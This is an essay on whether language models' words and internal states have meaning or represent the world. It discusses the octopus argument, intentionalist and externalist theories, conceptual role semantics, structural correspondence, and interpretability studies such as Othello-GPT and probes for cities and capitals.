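A chatbot's sentence "Your train leaves at nine" may be about a train, and so may some of the network activity that produced it. Philosophers who discuss the sentence mostly disagree about whether words can have meaning without a speaker who has intentions. Those who discuss the activity ask what would make a pattern of numbers about trains rather than something else or nothing.

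### The octopus

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that language models cannot learn meaning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) retells their thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its answers seem sensible, but when the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus cannot connect that signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a network trained on text is in the same position.

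Their argument has three premises:

1. A language model learns only from form, that is, from strings of symbols.
2. Meaning is a relation between symbols and something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn that relation from form alone.

Critics have attacked all three. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks the third is hasty, because statistical analysis can uncover properties that aren't explicit in the data. Word2Vec's training text had no labels marking "king" as masculine or "queen" as feminine, but the model's vectors reflect the difference. He accepts that this reply works better for relations among words than for relations between words and things.

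The conclusion is also about learning, and a person can produce meaningful words without having learned what they mean. If someone who knows no Hungarian copies out a Hungarian sentence, the copy still means something.

### Missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue for the claim in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, from two premises. The first is that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions. The second is that language models cannot have these intentions.

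They support the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they think she is talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false. Her intention therefore seems to determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

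Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a particular use of it with one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. They don't require the speaker to think about conventions. On their account, Sita intends to talk about the animal because a thought containing her concept of the animal causes her to say "bat".

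They give several reasons for denying that language models have even such implicit intentions. Tokenisers divide text by frequency, not meaning. "Bat" gets the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of equipment. Training rewards predicting tokens, so if the network intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. And because a program draws tokens partly at random, the same question can produce inconsistent answers.

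The point about vectors holds only for the vector that enters the network. Attention then revises that vector, and Nair, Scott and their colleagues found that the revised vectors differ between senses of a word. If a chatbot's vector for "bat" resembles its vectors for other animals, and this resemblance causes it to write about wings, the network has something like the state that explains Sita's remark. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that vectors, like marks on paper, are open to many interpretations, so nothing makes one of them about animals. But then their second premise depends on whether a network's internal states can have content.

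Much like the fictionalists Ruyant and Mallory, they explain the appearance of meaning as a pretence from which readers often learn something true.

### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) deny the octopus argument's first premise. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads it in a very short article and sends it as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

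Luke had never heard of Peano before, and his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, his message would be a true claim about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This view is called externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam argued, for example, that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to those who can.

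A network trained on the article that Luke read receives the same name with the same history. Its input is therefore more than bare form, even if the network has no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that the network's words refer. They think this depends on whether the network belongs to the speech community, and that membership may require an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They leave open whether a language model can have such an intention, but warn against setting a higher standard for machines than for children.

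Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but point out that Kripke himself required speakers to intend to use a name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so they are not talking about the emperor.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history is not enough to determine what it refers to. He starts from the idea that an explanation has to cite a difference. Only people with untreated syphilis get the disease paresis. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and José doesn't, as long as José doesn't have untreated syphilis too. In the same way, history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the liquid that fills the lakes on Twin Earth, a distant planet in a story of Putnam's. English speakers have always dealt with H₂O and never with XYZ. But history cannot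 explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present whenever anyone used the word for a sample of water. Deferring to chemists doesn't help much, since what they call water varies with the experiment.

This seems a good objection to the claim that history is sufficient. However, the way people use the word "water" with other words could single out water without an intention. For example, people say that water contains oxygen or freezes at zero degrees, and a language model reproduces much of this pattern.

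Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the externalist claim for names and for words like "water", and see a practical reason to want it to be true. If "Peano" in a generated biography referred to nobody, the statement that Peano taught in Bologna would be false only under a reader's interpretation, and checking such texts would become a dispute between readers about how to interpret them. But they doubt that the claim extends much further, because it is hard to say what the history of the word "democracy" leads back to, and "here" can refer to a place only if the speaker has a location.

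They then deny that words refer at all. In their view it is people who refer, by using words with intentions and a model of the world in their heads. They argue that a reader gets the same data from the ants' trail as from Luke's message, and that the difference lies in what the reader infers. This shows that nobody can tell the two apart from the string alone. The two could still differ in other ways, just as a good forgery looks like a real banknote but has a different origin.

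Other philosophers compare language models to copying devices. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that generated text inherits meaning in a similar way, because training makes the network sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a community whose texts look exactly like English but mean something else. A network trained on those texts would have the same weights, so they conclude that the weights don't respond to intelligibility.

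But the people who write the imagined texts understand them, so the texts still have meaning, though a different one. An externalist would also expect this result. People on Twin Earth who know no chemistry might think just as we do, but their word "water" refers to XYZ. If people who think alike can mean different things, so can networks with identical weights.

### Following a convention

Grindrod believes that much of this debate has used the wrong kind of theory. Many philosophers ask whether a language model meets the conditions for having meaningful mental states. He proposes asking instead whether it meets the conditions for using a public language, since these may be easier to satisfy. He argues against the claim that every meaningful use of a word needs an intention behind it. Following the philosopher Emma Borg, he points out that speakers' intentions may have been needed to establish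 a convention without being needed each time someone follows it.

Grindrod tries out two theories. The first is Gareth Evans's, which holds that a name belongs to a practice involving producers and consumers. Producers deal directly with the thing named and add information about it. Consumers use the name with information they have picked up from others, as everyone alive now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have stored a great deal of information about names, and even early models such as BERT and GPT-2 could often tell whether a name stood for a person, a place or an organisation. On this view their words refer, but only because people maintain the connection between names and things. Evans also required the user to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this condition.

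Ruth Millikan's theory needs even less from the user. She thinks a word survives because its effects are useful to both speakers and hearers, and that each use gets its meaning from the line of earlier uses it continues. The ants' trail doesn't belong to such a line because its shape is a coincidence. According to Grindrod, a language model's words do belong to one, because during training the network picked up the factors that led people to repeat those words. He admits that a network satisfies the theory in a rather non-human way, and he denies that the same is true of a simple table of word pairs. It is not obvious where meaning would begin between such a table and a network.

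The intention argument is most convincing when the text has several possible readings. If a chatbot writes only "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either of them. Without an intention, there may be no fact about which reading is correct. But if someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers that bats can, the question and the conventions of English leave only one sensible reading. Those conventions apply because developers trained the network to continue English text as English speakers would. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch similarly argues that a network's design can play the role that a speaker's intention plays for Kripke. So the argument gives good reason to think that some outputs have no definite meaning, but not that all outputs lack one.

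New names are harder to explain for Grindrod and anyone else who thinks that words inherit their reference from earlier uses. A chatbot can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and make up a name for one part of it. That name has no earlier uses, and a system that can only borrow names from existing practices cannot start a new one. Millière and Buckner describe two responses. Lederman and Mahowald would credit the network with intentions if this best explains its behaviour. Jessica Pepp suggests that it may have a more basic ability to keep a particular object in mind. Both responses depend on what happens inside the network.

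### Meaning as conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the octopus argument's second premise, that meaning is a relation to something outside language. Their argument, as Millière and Buckner explain it, starts from terms such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful although it is hard or impossible to point to what they stand for. Piantadosi and Hill think a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, especially from the inferences it takes part in. Someone who understands "perpetual motion machine" can infer that such a machine would need no fuel. People use these roles when they write, so text contains a lot of evidence from which a network could learn them.

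The theory works best for logical words. Anyone who accepts "It is cold and it is wet" may infer "It is cold", and anyone who accepts each part may infer the whole. Perhaps to mean *and* by a word is just to use it according to these rules.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the rules are only a pattern that things other than thoughts can share. An electronic AND gate has a high output voltage only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". But if low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is true whenever at least one input is true. The pattern of voltages does not determine which interpretation is right. They conclude that a network's "and" can mean *and* only if the sentences it joins already mean something.

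A large network of concepts would leave less room for reinterpretation than a single gate, but it might not eliminate the problem. Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, connected conceptual roles with perception and action, which would help tie those roles to the world. A model trained only on text lacks those connections, but a system that accepts photographs and operates software has some of them. Millière and Buckner add two other difficulties. If every role depends on every other, any change of opinion could change the meaning of every concept. It is also unclear whether the statistical relations a network learns are inferences, which can be right or wrong, or only imitate them.

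### Exploited correspondence

Williams takes a different approach, based on structural correspondence. Like isomorphism, this pairs up the parts of two things so that the relations among them match. Suppose that a network's activity in one direction is 0.2 when it processes text about the fall of Constantinople (1453), 0.5 for the French Revolution (1789) and 0.9 for the first Moon landing (1969). The order of the numbers matches the order of the events.

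Such matches are far too common to suffice for representation. The same three numbers also match any three buildings arranged by height. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, and divides this requirement into two conditions.

The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the relation. For example, the neurons in someone's brain might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match some pattern in the surroundings. If nothing in the brain responds to the shades, they don't represent the pattern.

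The second condition, success relevance, is that the system must do its task well because of the match. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, correspond to distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its own patterns, their match with the asteroids would not explain how well the frog caught flies.

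Rats seem to meet both conditions. A rat's brain contains place cells, each most active in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected. According to several models of how rats plan a route, the brain runs through these connections in advance to find a short path. If the connections didn't match the layout of the maze, the rat would choose worse routes.

Representation also has to allow for mistakes. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain brain state in a frog, but bees occasionally cause it too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent flies or bees, and a frog that snapped at a bee would have made no mistake. The usual solution is that the state represents what it has the function of detecting, which is flies, because detecting them helped the frog's ancestors eat. In a language model, training takes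 the place of evolution by keeping whatever helps with the task.

### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict moves in the board game Othello. It learned only from lists of moves, without seeing a board or being told the rules. Millière and Buckner present it as perhaps the most compelling evidence that a language model could have a world model, which they define as an internal representation that preserves the structure of what it represents and affects behaviour.

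In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black ones on e4 and d5. If Black plays d3, the disc on d4 turns black, and White can reply on c3, e3 or c5. Knowing the colour of each disc helps to predict a legal reply, but the list of moves doesn't include the colours.

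Researchers found that they could decode the state of the board from the network's activity using linear probes. When they edited the activity so that a probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

The opening shows what such an edit should do. If the network treats d4 as white after Black has played d3, it should stop predicting c3, because that move no longer traps anything. It should still predict e3 and c5, and it should also predict d2, d6 and f4, which now trap black discs against the white disc on d4. No real game can reach this position, because playing d3 turns d4 black, so a network that had only memorised games would have no example to copy.

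Both of Williams's conditions seem to hold. The network's predictions depend on its internal board, and they are legal because that board matches the real one. When the two differ, the network predicts moves that are legal on the internal board, as we would expect from a mistaken representation.

But later research, including work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in 2024, suggests that Othello-GPT works out the board by combining many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than by following a single, consistent procedure. Critics call this a "bag of heuristics". One rule might be that if Black has just opened with d3, then d4 is black. Each rule works in some positions, and together they usually give the right answer.

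This finding mainly concerns how the network works out the state of the board. The network could still represent the board, just as a chart drawn from dozens of unreliable reports is still a chart if a crew steers by it. But if different rules give different colours for the same square, and different parts of the network use different answers, it is doubtful that the network represents a single board. The heuristics are therefore stronger evidence that the network fails a demanding standard, which requires a world model to be consistent across the whole game, than that it fails the minimal definition. An even stricter standard would require the network to use its board to try out sequences of moves in advance, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it does.

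Transformers can learn general mechanisms as well as collections of local rules. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs that assign values to variables. If a program sets a to 3, b to a, and c to b, the network has to work out that c is 3. It relied on shallow shortcuts early in training, but later developed a general mechanism in which specialised attention heads passed information along the chain of assignments, whatever the variables or values were. Wu and colleagues confirmed this mechanism by altering the network's activity.

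In both experiments, the text completely determines the facts, because a full list of moves fixes the state of an Othello board and a program fixes the values of its variables. Ordinary text is often incomplete or false, so these results don't show that a network trained on it represents cities or historical events.

### Maps of the real world

Researchers have found many correspondences between language models' internal states and the real world. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors that BERT and two similar models produced for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the activity of Llama 2 and Pythia models.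 The probes also worked for places and dates they had not been trained on.

Williams points out that these matches have a rival explanation. How people write about turquoise and navy reflects how similar the colours look, so a network that captured only the statistics of colour words would also match the colours. To find out what the network represents, researchers have to discover whether it exploits its correspondence with the colours or with the word statistics.

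Jack Merullo and colleagues tested causal sensitivity with capital cities. When a model answered that the capital of Poland was Warsaw, certain layers added a particular vector to the network's activity, and without this step the model would have answered "Poland". With invented two-dimensional vectors, for example, adding (3, 1) might turn (1, 2) for Poland into (4, 3) for Warsaw. When the researchers added the vector from the Poland case during the processing of other countries, the model answered Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia. In 37 per cent of cases the added vector had no effect, and often it only moved the right capital higher in the list of candidates. Still, the results suggest that the network's answers depend on a relation between vectors that matches the relation between countries and capitals.

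Whether the network succeeds because it matches real capitals or because it matches what people write about them depends partly on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A base model that kept answering "Warsaw" would still be predicting text correctly, but a model trained to give true answers would be making a mistake if it said "Warsaw". Williams concludes that the two models have different tasks, even if they give the same answer.

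A base model could still represent real capitals as a step towards predicting text. For example, it might retrieve the true answer and then change it to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. Williams proposes an experiment to test this. People may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja, so the pattern of words that occur together may differ from the pattern of real capitals. Researchers could push a network's activity towards each pattern separately and see which change improves its performance more.

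Chen and colleagues did roughly half of this in 2023. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Then they pushed the activity for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from the position the probe linked to its true coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could. Williams thinks the evidence is incomplete because Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, although the models were trained only to predict text, and because they did not test the rival pattern of word statistics.

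If training determines what counts as success for a network, fine-tuning could change what the network represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that a network's states can be about the world if training selected them for carrying information that leads to successful behaviour. On their view, fine-tuning that rewards accurate answers can select states in this way, and prediction alone can do so in certain domains. They think images and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for states to be about the world. A network trained on photographs might represent only patterns of pixels if nothing in its training rewarded it for being right about the objects photographed.

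Grindrod finds it odd that such a small part of training should determine whether a model's states have content, when most of the model's abilities come from pretraining. This objection was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it is weaker now that developers train models extensively on problems with checkable answers, which has greatly improved their reasoning. Rewarding a model for correct proofs and working programs, however, does not by itself select it for getting facts such as Tokyo's location right. Whether its states are about the world may therefore vary from one subject to another.

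The evidence is also weaker for complete statements than for places and dates. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to read from a network whether a statement was true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They were evidently detecting a feature that correlated with truth in the original set, such as being a simple, affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

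### Representation for a user and for the system

Williams and philosophers of scientific models both add something to structural similarity, which is too common to explain representation by itself. A scientific model represents its target because someone outside the model uses it that way, under some construal. On Williams's account, an internal state represents something because of what it does for the system that contains it.

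A language model's states can represent something for researchers without representing it for the model itself, and vice versa. A psychologist could use BERT's colour vectors as a rough model of how similar colours look to people, even if BERT uses only the statistics of colour words. Othello-GPT was using its internal representation of the board before any researcher had thought to look for one. Using BERT's vectors for a different purpose would change what they represent for psychology but not what, if anything, they represent for BERT.

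The two kinds of representation also have different standards of error. Someone using a scientific model can accept a mismatch between the model and what it represents as a harmless idealisation. But whether a language model's internal state is mistaken depends on the function that training gave it, not on what a researcher is willing to accept.

In practice, researchers often look for both with the same experiments. They edit a network's record of a game board, or of whether a subject is singular or plural, to see whether later processing depends on that record. Linguists need this evidence to claim that the network gets the right results for the right reasons, and philosophers need it to claim that the record has content for the network. Philosophers must also show that training selected the record because it matched the world. Millière and Buckner consider it controversial whether any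 full-sized language model has met that condition for anything outside language.
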